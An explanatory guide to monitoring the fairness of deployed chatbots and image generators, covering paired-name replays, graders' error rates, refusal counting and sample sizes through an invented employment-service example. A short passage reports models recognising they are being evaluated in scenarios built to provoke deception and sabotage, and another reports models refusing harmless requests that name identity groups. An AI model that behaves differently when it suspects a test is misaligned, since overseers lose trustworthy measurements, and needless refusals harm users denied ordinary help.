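# Monitoring the fairness of deployed generative models with automated graders, human raters and red teams

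## What unfair output is, and what each of the three methods can detect

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a prompt, which is a request usually made in ordinary language. Companies and public bodies build these models into chatbots, writing assistants and image generators. Besides the model, the deployed system that people use includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes and users normally do not see), content filters, settings such as how much randomness goes into each reply, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. Changing any of these can change what different users get, even if the model stays the same.

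A generative model's output is fair if the model treats groups of people without unjustified differences in quality, accuracy, access or portrayal, both in what it produces and in what it refuses to produce. Operators monitor fairness with three methods. Automated graders, today usually language models, score outputs in bulk against written criteria. Human raters judge a smaller sample, also against written criteria. Red teams are people or programs that search for inputs that make the model fail.

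An invented public employment service has a chatbot that drafts CVs and gives job advice. Jobseekers type in their work history and ask what to apply for, what salary to ask for, or how to word a gap in employment. The chatbot keeps each user's first name in memory. Counsellors at the service also use it to draft CVs for clients. It handles 50,000 conversations a month, far more than the staff could read. Austria's public employment service runs a similar chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, which is built on ChatGPT and answers questions about occupations and training. It was criticised for recommending science programmes to men and the humanities to women, according to *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The OECD's register of AI policies lists one major update to the chatbot, which combined a visual redesign with changes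 to reduce gender bias.

### Why measures for yes-or-no decisions do not carry over

Researchers worked out the standard fairness measures for classifiers, programs that sort cases into bins: lend or do not lend, interview or do not interview. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, discuss three of them. Applied to a program that picks applicants for interview, they look like this:

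| Measure | Ratio that has to be equal in every group |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity (equal selection rates) | applicants invited ÷ all applicants |
| Equalized odds | suitable applicants invited ÷ all suitable applicants, and unsuitable applicants invited ÷ all unsuitable applicants |
| Calibration | suitable applicants invited ÷ all applicants invited |

Every ratio in the table counts decisions, and the last two measures also compare those decisions with a correct answer, such as whether the person was suitable. A draft CV provides neither, because nobody has been selected or rejected and there is no single correct CV for a given work history.

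Generated texts can score equally well on quality across groups and still lead to unequal treatment, so an operator who only compares average scores can miss unfairness. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated hiring process. The researchers generated 250 CVs for a social worker's job and gave each one four names, typical of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised the CVs, and the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. For every model, the groups' scores lay within 0.02 of each other, and Llama-2-7B scored slightly higher than Gemma-2-2B. But when another language model played the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White applicants for interview at a rate about 5% higher than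 Black or Hispanic applicants with identical CVs. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%. The bias shrank considerably when Llama-2-7B summarised the CVs without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, which suggests that the summaries were its main source. Because the hiring manager was simulated, the experiment is weak evidence of how large such gaps are in real hiring.

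Judging fairness also requires a target. Should half the pictures of a "CEO" show women, or should the share match that among chief executives in the user's country? Anthis and colleagues treat this as an open question. They argue more broadly that no general-purpose model can be fair in every context at once, and they recommend evaluating fairness separately for each use. Gender should not affect a lending decision, for example, but a medical answer may depend on it. The employment service is better placed than most operators to evaluate fairness this way, because it knows what its chatbot is for and roughly who uses it.

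### Kinds of unfair output

Stereotyped portrayal is the easiest kind of unfair output to picture. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators. Depending on the version, 82–99% of the scientists were men, while women make up 48% of the US scientific workforce. Software labelled the gender of each face, and one of the researchers checked only 50 images by hand, agreeing with the software on 48. An error rate near 4% could not produce a gap this large. Stereotyping is harder to see in text. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had a 2024 version of ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs for named applicants in 54 occupations. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and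 had 0.92 years less relevant experience, a difference no one could notice from reading a single CV.

Some users get worse answers than others to the same request. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, had a language model put them into English at varying levels of fluency, and ran 5,000 of the results through 34 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). Less fluent requests got worse replies, which echoed the requests' weak organisation and thin vocabulary but not their spelling mistakes. Each one-point drop on a four-point fluency scale went with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point quality scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of only about 0.21 points. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores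 tracked human judgement only moderately (a correlation of 0.55), so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution. The direction still matters for the employment service, because the jobseekers who most need help wording a CV are likely to get weaker drafts.

Refusals can also be unequal. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model of that year, refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less-educated non-native speaker of English, against 3.61% with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase, so the pattern does not apply to chatbots in general. Refusals may also depend on whom a request is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and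 Levy (2025) asked 2024 models for hostile text about various groups, and the models refused more often when the target was Mexicans than when it was Americans, Canadians or the French. Models can also err the other way, refusing harmless requests merely because they name an identity group, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) documents. These problems are easy to miss because many audits discard refusals as missing data and examine only the text the model returned, as Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) point out in *Position*.

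Unfair output also includes unequal recommendations about third parties, such as job applicants whom a recruiter asks a model to assess. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models the role of a hiring manager and showed each one 24,024 pairs of CVs. The two CVs in a pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The models had to answer yes or no to a phone interview, so selection rates do apply here. The yes rate of GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-associated names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-associated names. Gao and colleagues count both directions as unequal treatment. A monitor that tests only for bias against the group expected to face it, here Black applicants, would have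 passed all the later models.

### The user and the person the output is about

Unfair output can wrong the user, as when a chatbot refuses a request from a non-native speaker, or someone outside the conversation, as when it treats job applicants unequally. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024), OpenAI's study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's replies, calls fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to people whom a system ranks or assesses "third-person". Most earlier research concerned third-person fairness, although people probably use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

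First-person unfairness appears in job advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent leading models 86,000 requests for help with a job negotiation, varying the candidate's gender while holding qualifications and occupation constant. In their main experiment, all four models suggested higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, $1,594. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate over, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. The requests didn't mention children or preferences. A user has little reason to complain, because flexible hours are good advice for someone who wants them and she never sees what the chatbot would have told a man.

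The employment service has to check fairness both to the chatbot's user and to the person the text describes. When a jobseeker drafts her own CV, she is both. When a counsellor drafts it for her, she is a third party, and the name in the chatbot's memory is the counsellor's. Testers usually check both kinds of fairness with paired prompts, two requests that are identical except for a sign of group membership such as a name or a dialect. To test fairness to the user, they vary the stored name or the way the user writes. To test fairness to a client, they vary the name in the CV and keep the user's name and writing style the same.

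### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Some people who ask for unbiased AI mean equal treatment of demographic groups, as in the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights, which Zollo and colleagues quote as barring systems that "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on race and other protected characteristics. Others mean political neutrality, as in a US government procurement memo on unbiased AI. The two require different tests because a system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a chatbot could give every user the same slanted account of minimum-wage law, which treats demographic groups alike but isn't politically neutral, or it could avoid politics entirely and still suggest lower salaries to women.

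The same output can be unfair under both meanings. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse, mixed-gender pictures of historical figures who, as Anthis and colleagues note, had almost all been men of European descent. This is inaccurate portrayal under the first meaning and can count as ideological slant under the second. Anyone monitoring fairness therefore has to state which meaning they are measuring, or readers will each assume their own.

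The invented employment service measures demographic unfairness. Its written standard is that the same work history should lead to an equally good CV and the same advice whatever the person's gender, apparent ethnic origin or fluency in the national language, unless the person has stated a preference that justifies a difference.

### What each method answers

Automated graders measure how often outputs are unfair. They produce an unfair-output rate, which is the share of outputs in a defined set that count as unfair under the chosen criteria. The difference between two groups' rates is called a disparity. Some faults are so rare that finding them requires checking many outputs. In OpenAI's name study, the grader found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs, so a person who read 500 pairs would more likely than not find none.

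An automated grader can apply its criteria to many outputs, but its results don't show whether people would consider the flagged outputs unfair. Finding that out requires human raters. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, but a claim that an output is unfair ultimately depends on human judgement.

Red teams look for failures that graders and raters can miss. Graders and raters judge only the outputs they are given, using criteria written in advance. A red team might find that an employment chatbot gives sound advice until a user mentions a prison sentence, or that its tone changes after a dozen messages in broken grammar. Because the attackers chose the inputs, the share of attacks that succeed is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter the fault.

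Two numbers describe how far a grader's flags deserve trust. Sensitivity is the share of truly unfair outputs that it flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the employment service grades 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are in truth unfair, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Truly unfair | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
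| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 13.5% of outputs as unfair when the true rate is 5%, and about 70% of its flags are false alarms. Acceptable outputs outnumber unfair ones nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct flags. Improving sensitivity alone would make the estimate worse. A grader that caught all 50 unfair outputs and still flagged the same 95 acceptable ones would give a rate of 14.5%.

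### The pipeline in order

A monitoring pipeline puts the three methods to work in seven steps. For the employment service they run as follows.

1. Select. The service decides which outputs to examine: a sample of real conversations, replies to paired prompts, or both. This choice can settle the verdict. Vladimirova and colleagues held one model to a 5% ceiling on stereotyped wording; when it continued stories it broke the ceiling for every group they tested, and when it wrote personnel memos it broke it for none.
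2. Grade. The automated grader scores every selected output, refusals included, against the service's written standard.
3. Check. Human raters judge some of the same outputs without seeing the grader's scores. These doubly judged outputs form the check sample, from which the service estimates sensitivity and specificity.
4. Correct. Statisticians use the check sample to adjust the grader's raw rate, which in the example above means getting from 13.5% back towards 5%, with a margin of error.
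5. Probe. A red team searches for faults outside the sample and the criteria. What it finds goes back into the first two steps as new prompts and new criteria.
6. Compare over time. The service repeats the measurement to detect drift, a change in what the chatbot outputs for the same kind of request, for instance after the supplier replaces the model.
7. Act. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether a confirmed fault calls for a new system prompt, a different model or the withdrawal of a feature, and then has the same tests run again on the repaired system.

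## Choosing which outputs to examine

A measurement of a chatbot's fairness covers only the outputs chosen for grading. An operator can get these outputs from three sources. It can sample users' conversations from live traffic. It can replay real requests with a changed group signal, such as a man's name in memory instead of a woman's. Or it can write a fixed set of test prompts to run every month. A fault that is obvious in one source can be impossible to see in another.

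### Live traffic

A random sample of live conversations is the best way to estimate how often a fault reaches users, because it contains real requests in users' own words and in their real proportions. It also shows how the chatbot answered with the system prompt, memory and filters it had at the time.

The sample has to be random. Complaints are easy to collect, but they overrepresent errors. One accuracy test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, used ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI expects error rates on these to be much higher than in ordinary use. Complaints are even less useful for finding unfairness, because users don't see what the chatbot tells other people.

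Even a random sample rarely shows who the users are. Most operators have no record of their users' gender or ethnicity, and names can only partly substitute for one. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues did their study. The employment service has a client register with each person's gender and age, but it needs a legal basis to link the register to chat logs. Also, when a counsellor drafts a client's CV, the chat appears under the counsellor's account. The remaining evidence is the text, which is enough to compare fluent writers with less fluent ones but allows few other comparisons.

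Even if the service could link the two, a gap between men and women in live traffic would be hard to interpret. If women's CVs come out shorter, the chatbot may be treating the same work history differently, or the women in the sample may have shorter work histories. But live traffic can expose disparities that swapping names would not. Suppose the chatbot is bad at wording career gaps for childcare, whoever asks. If most of the people who ask are women, women get worse service on average, but changing the name on a request to a man's would produce the same bad answer.

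Live traffic also leaves out everyone who tried the chatbot, got a useless reply and gave up. If one group gives up more often, its remaining conversations will make the group's experience look better than it was.

Privacy also limits what can be examined and published. A CV contains an address and a date of birth, and the conversation around it may mention an illness or a prison sentence. Software can remove such details before anyone reads the text, but monitoring relies on names and places as signals of group membership. Operators who publish results often have to withhold figures for very small groups, because a table cell covering three people can identify them. Withholding the figures protects them but also hides any disparity that affects them.

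### Replaying real requests under different names

Replaying works even when demographic data is missing, because the tester supplies the group signal. The largest published example is OpenAI's name study, which covered six OpenAI models and millions of interactions. Eloundou and colleagues released it in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The researchers took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations, since a first message usually makes sense on its own. They had ChatGPT answer each message twice, with a different name stored each time. The names signalled two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). ChatGPT can learn a name through its memory or custom instructions, a text in which users describe themselves. The researchers tried both, and the biases they measured with each method correlated highly.

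A language model, GPT-4o, read the requests and sorted them into nine domains and 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, which together covered about a third of all prompts. It then compared the replies in three ways. First, it scored their quality on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups. Second, it described how replies to the two groups differed. For example, stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists. Third, it judged whether each pair of replies showed a harmful stereotype.

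For that last judgement, the researchers gave GPT-4o the request and the two replies but not which group had received which. It had to decide whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. It judged every pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time. The researchers hid the groups because an earlier version had named them, and GPT-4o had then marked almost any difference as harmful, often giving the same verdict when the groups were swapped.

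The researchers did not read private chats. Software removed personal information, GPT-4o processed the conversations, and the researchers saw only totals and generic descriptions. The examples they published or showed to human raters came from LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations.

#### The net measure

One request in the LMSYS collection was for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the stored name was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley.

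Because a chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, a single pair can look like a stereotype by accident. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from another. The forward rate is the share of pairs in which the replies match the stereotype, here education for the woman and engineering for the man. The reverse rate is the share in which the same two replies went the other way round. Suppose women get the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%:

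| | Man gets education (40%) | Man gets engineering (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman gets education (60%)** | 24%, same answer | 36%, forward |
| **Woman gets engineering (40%)** | 16%, reverse | 24%, same answer |

The net rate is 36% minus 16%, or 20 points. If both groups got each answer half the time, the forward and reverse rates would both be 25% and the net rate would be zero, although a quarter of the pairs would look stereotyped when viewed individually. In general, if women get the education answer with probability *p* and men with probability *q*, the net rate is *p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − *q*. For Ashley and Anthony, the net rate is about 45 points, provided the grader marks every mixed pair as harmful.

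The study's overall score is the average of this net rate over all requests, so positive and negative rates can cancel out. A request with a net rate of +20 points and another with −20 average to zero, even though names change the answers to both. Eloundou and colleagues rarely found negative rates, so this probably had little effect on their results. A monitor for a single product should still look at the rates task by task.

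#### What the study found, and how far the human check supports it

The study's figure of under 0.1% for harmful gender stereotypes is a net rate on randomly chosen chats. Older models reached about 1% in some domains, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates. Requests to write a story produced stereotypes more often than any other task. Eloundou and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning OpenAI applies late in training greatly reduced the bias. OpenAI's own summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), uses a different base for its headline figure. Of the cases where a name changed the answer, fewer than 1% reflected a harmful stereotype.

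All these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers had a diverse group of crowd workers rate pairs from the public chats. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings for gender, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. The gender result is therefore much more reliable. GPT-4o also found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. For the Hispanic–White comparison, this could be because ChatGPT produced few of them or because the grader failed to recognise them, and the researchers can't tell which from this study.

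Even the gender check is limited, because the human raters judged public chats while the headline rates come from private ones. People may well ask different things when their conversations could become public, so agreement on public chats doesn't guarantee agreement on private ones. The privacy rule that barred staff from reading users' conversations made this limitation unavoidable. It also means that outsiders can copy the method but can't reproduce the figures.

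Replaying also misses some disparities. Changing the stored name doesn't change the user's writing style, so the name study could not have found the effect of fluency that Zhou and colleagues measured. Using only first messages leaves out any effects that build up over a long conversation. Requests can also contain other signs of group membership. A CV that lists captaincy of a women's football team still suggests a woman after the name is changed, and in German, job titles usually reveal the writer's gender. The tester has to edit these signs too, or leave such requests out. The name study was also mostly limited to English and to names common in the United States.

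### Fixed test prompts

OpenAI has since replaced all six models, but it still runs a version of the test. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes a conversation in which the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-4o, by then two years old, still does the grading. The test has over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias on them. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its result was within the margin of error of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's. OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 in July and presented the results in a chart without discussing them.

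A replay study has thus become a fixed test, which lets OpenAI compare one model with the next on the same prompts without going back to private chats. Dividing by ten is questionable, however, because the prompts were hard for GPT-4o-mini and may not be ten times harder than average for a model released two years later. If the newer model no longer has GPT-4o-mini's faults but has others, the score will fall whether or not users get fairer answers. The later version also compares only male and female names, so it omits the racial comparisons, where the original study's evidence was weakest.

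A program can also write the prompts. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025), a language model scores the answers to generated questions, and the program then alters the questions and tries new subjects to find areas where bias is more likely. Parental care was one such area for differences between the sexes. One version of the method names the group, which gives a clear baseline. The other only implies it, for instance through a first name, which is closer to how people talk to chatbots. The employment service could use such a program to find weak spots its staff hadn't thought of, but it could not use the share of biased answers to estimate what jobseekers experience, because the program seeks out questions that are likely to produce bias.

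Another weakness of fixed prompts is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which matters more with recent models. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% of the runs contained reasoning about a possible evaluation, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In scenarios that the evaluation group Apollo Research built to provoke deception and sabotage, the figure was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting. These tests concerned misconduct by AI agents and don't show that a model writes fairer CVs when it suspects a test, but they give an operator a reason to include some real requests alongside the fixed prompts.

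### One model, opposite verdicts

The stories and personnel memos that led Vladimirova and colleagues to opposite verdicts came from one experiment, in which they kept the model fixed and varied the test. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women working as chief executives, nurses, engineers and teachers. The researchers used four families of prompts, each in five wordings, at two levels of randomness and with five repetitions, which came to 3,200 outputs. A program then searched each output for words from a list of stereotyped terms such as "submissive", "emotional" and "radical". The researchers compared the highest rate in any of the four groups with the 5% ceiling:

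| Type of text requested | Highest rate in any group | Groups above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | some |
| Story | 23% | all |
| Report of a workplace incident | 13% | some |
| Personnel memo | 4% | none |

Two things weaken the result a little. The list includes words that are ordinary in fiction, such as "quiet", "traditional" and "emotional", so part of the 23% is probably storytelling and not stereotyping. Each percentage in the table also comes from 200 outputs, so chance could easily produce the difference between 4% for memos (eight outputs) and 6.5% for applicants (thirteen), though it can't explain the difference between 4% and 23%.

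Even with the four families pooled, the rate was 10.4% for Muslim men and 5.3% for Muslim women, though Vladimirova and colleagues write that the groups then look nearly identical. An auditor who looked only at the five-point gap, and not at the ratio, might pass the model without noticing that the men's rate was about twice the women's.

The level of randomness can also change a verdict. The same researchers told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which. Given a hint about hobbies, designed to favour Elena, the model picked her in 50% of replies and Philippe in 26% at low randomness. At higher randomness it picked her in 26% and him in 28%. Each figure comes from 50 replies, so Philippe's lead at higher randomness is a single reply. The model's explanations did not clarify the results. In one reply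 it described birdwatching as a hobby that needs little travel, which suited a manager, and in another as one that often requires travel.

#### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues don't conclude that there is one right set of prompts. They propose that anyone who publishes a fairness result attach a Fairness Card, a short standard description of how they got it. The card has eight required entries:

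1. the model's version, and whether the test used the product or the developer interface
2. the intended users and uses
3. the harms in question, and whose view of harm counts
4. the groups, including combinations such as Muslim women
5. the prompts, settings, number of samples and treatment of refusals
6. the measures, the grader or rating instructions, and the thresholds
7. any corrections to the system and their side effects
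8. the plan for monitoring after release

If privacy law or a contract prevents the release of data, the card has to state what is missing and why, who had access, and which protections the operator applied.

One objection is that companies will fill in the card and carry on as before. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so that people can at least see what they disagree about. They concede that an operator can still choose prompts that give flattering results. The employment service can guard against this by fixing its prompt families and thresholds before it sees any results, and by publishing the worst group's figure next to the average.

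### Refusals belong in the count

Discarding refusals can hide a large disparity. Suppose the service takes 1,000 requests from fluent writers and 1,000 from less fluent writers:

| | Fluent writers | Less fluent writers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 100 |
| Answered | 980 | 900 |
| Poor answers | 49 | 45 |
| Poor answers as a share of answers | 5% | 5% |
| Refused or poor, as a share of requests | 6.9% | 14.5% |

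If refusals are left out, the chatbot appears to serve fluent and less fluent jobseekers equally well, even though the less fluent are about twice as likely to get no usable answer. Leaving refusals out can even make a system look better as it gets worse. For example, if a new filter blocks the requests that the chatbot used to answer badly, the average quality of the remaining answers goes up.

If an audit uses paired prompts and drops a pair as incomplete when the chatbot answers one request and refuses the other, it loses the pairs with the largest possible difference in access. The program in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* gives its highest scores only to biased answers that are not refusals. That makes sense for finding biased text, but an operator who adopts its questions has to count refusals separately.

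Some refusals are right. The chatbot should decline to invent a diploma, whoever asks, so the comparison has to be between similar requests. The service also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Vladimirova and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry", and separately for deflections such as "it depends", where the model replies without giving a definite answer. Phrase lists are easy to check but crude. They would count a cover letter that begins by apologising for a late application as a refusal. In their Qwen experiment, the refusal rates of the four groups differed by at most one output in 800, so leaving refusals out would have changed nothing, but the researchers had to count them to know that.

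### The product and the developer interface

Companies usually offer a model both as a product, such as a website or an app, and through a developer interface, which lets other programs send it requests. Testers like the developer interface because they can send thousands of prompts automatically. But it may lack the product's system prompt, memory, web search or filters, so the outputs they test may differ from those that the product's users see.

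A dispute before the US midterm elections concerned which outputs a test had examined. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, including about one in three from Anthropic's Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the website.

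If so, the interface doesn't explain Claude's result. The nonprofit could give that answer only because it had tested both, which many testers don't do. The test measured accuracy and didn't compare groups of users, but the lesson also applies to fairness, perhaps more strongly, because memory and filters can both lead to unequal treatment. A name can affect the replies only if the interface passes it to the model.

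Developers' own tests often leave out parts of the product as well. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra card without the surrounding safeguards, to check the model itself. That is sensible, but the results do not show an operator what users get. The employment service should therefore send its test requests through the same page that jobseekers use, with a test account for each stored name. If that is too slow for the whole set, the service can run a few hundred prompts with and without the page and see whether the results agree.

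### How many outputs to examine

The number of outputs needed depends mainly on how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains none is 0.999 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that chance must fall to 5%, which takes 2,995 outputs. Dividing three by the fault rate approximates this sample size.

Comparing two groups takes far more. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates in the two groups. The usual formula for the number of outputs in each group is

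*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference where there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Rate of the fault | Outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Outputs per group to tell this rate from double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 430 |
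| 1% | 299 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 23,500 |

OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how large a sample may be needed to compare rare failures. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model and its predecessor, looking for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitoring program flagged 34 runs of the new model (0.063%) and 73 of the old one (0.135%), a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. With 2,000 tasks, OpenAI would have expected about one flag for the new model and three for the old, too few to tell the models apart.

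The employment service would struggle to collect the number of outputs in the last row of the table. If 12% of its 50,000 monthly conversations come from less fluent writers, that gives it 6,000 a month, and it would need about four months of complete traffic to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. By then the supplier may have changed the model. Replays can make up for a shortage of users, because the service can run any request under both a man's and a woman's name and compare the replies, but they don't increase the variety of requests. The formula assumes independent outputs, so 23,500 replies to the same 50 prompts would be good evidence about those prompts but weak evidence about the rest of the traffic.

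A reasonable monthly plan for the service would be 3,000 live conversations drawn at random, 5,000 first messages replayed under names that signal different groups, and 300 fixed pairs for situations that are rare but serious, such as a prison sentence or a disability. The live sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a fault that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. The grader from the earlier example catches 80% of unfair outputs, so the chance of flagging at least one case would be 91%. That grader also flags 10% of acceptable outputs, so the service would have to find the real cases among about 300 false alarms.

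## Automated graders and their errors

The employment service's monthly plan produces at least 13,600 texts to judge, counting both replies in each pair, so a program has to do most of the judging. Its mistakes affect every rate and disparity the service calculates.

### How a grader works

The operator turns an ordinary language model into a grader by writing criteria and putting them in a prompt with the user's request and the chatbot's reply. The grader returns its verdict in a fixed format so that other software can count the verdicts.

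A grader prompted only to judge whether a CV is biased has to supply its own definition of bias. Narrow yes-or-no questions work better, such as whether the CV omits a qualification the user mentioned, whether the reply brings up children when the user didn't, or whether it refuses or deflects a request the chatbot is meant to answer.

The operator also decides how much the grader sees at once. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three formats. In direct assessment, the grader scores one output on a numerical scale. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs. In rubric-based grading, it gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria. A grader that reads one CV at a time can spot a missing qualification. But if the chatbot suggests a salary of €38,000 to a woman and €42,000 to a man with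 the same work history, each reply looks reasonable alone, and only a grader that sees both can find the difference.

Grading replies in pairs introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it among the most studied faults of language-model graders, along with sensitivity to a reply's length and emotional tone. The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders, as OpenAI did in its name study. If one run picks a winner and the other is a tie, Pombal and colleagues keep the winner. If the runs pick different winners, they record a tie. An operator should also count these contradictions, because a large number suggests that the criterion is unclear.

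If the grader gives a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which an output counts as unfair. Lowering the threshold catches more unfair outputs but also flags more acceptable ones. Verdicts on outputs that score close to the threshold are also unstable. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an audit of stereotypes in seven models, had GPT-5.4-mini grade 200 responses twice with randomness turned off. Twelve of its verdicts on stereotyping changed, mostly for long texts that scored close to the threshold of 3 on a four-point scale.

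### Trained classifiers

Toxicity classifiers are an older kind of grader. Developers train them on texts that people have labelled as offensive or harmless, and the classifiers then score how toxic a new text is likely to be. They are fast and cheap, but an operator can't rewrite their criteria, because the criteria come from the labels. Perspective API, long the standard toxicity classifier in research, shuts down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

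Classifiers often respond to a word without accounting for how it is used. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite tests of four systems on sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights". The systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of these harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training texts. In another experiment the paper cites, annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when they knew that the writer probably spoke African American English.

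Newer systems have not solved this. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless look-alikes. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

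A toxicity classifier would be of very little use for checking the fairness of the employment service's CVs, because a CV that gives a woman too little experience contains no offensive words. But the filters around a chatbot often include these classifiers, which can cause unequal refusals, so the service still needs to know what errors they make.

### Known answers and norms

An automated grader can check the accuracy of an answer about voting hours against an answer key, but to check fairness it must apply a norm, and it may do so consistently in a way that the people who wrote the norm didn't intend. The closest substitute for an answer key is a set of examples that people have already judged.

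Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, gave 12 models scenarios that express a stereotype, drawn from four such datasets, and asked whether each was biased. The models wrongly called between 3% (DeepSeek-R1) and 33% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the scenarios unbiased. Larger models did not reliably make fewer errors. The Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters missed 11%, while the one with 1.5 billion missed 4%. Because every scenario was biased, a model that always answered "biased" would have scored perfectly, so the study measures sensitivity but not specificity.

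Models missed biased answers more often when the question was not negative. For example, they detected bias more readily in an answer to "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" than in an answer to a question about who was giving the other person a chance to learn to use it. A grader for job advice could have the same weakness, because advice that steers women towards caring work usually sounds like a compliment.

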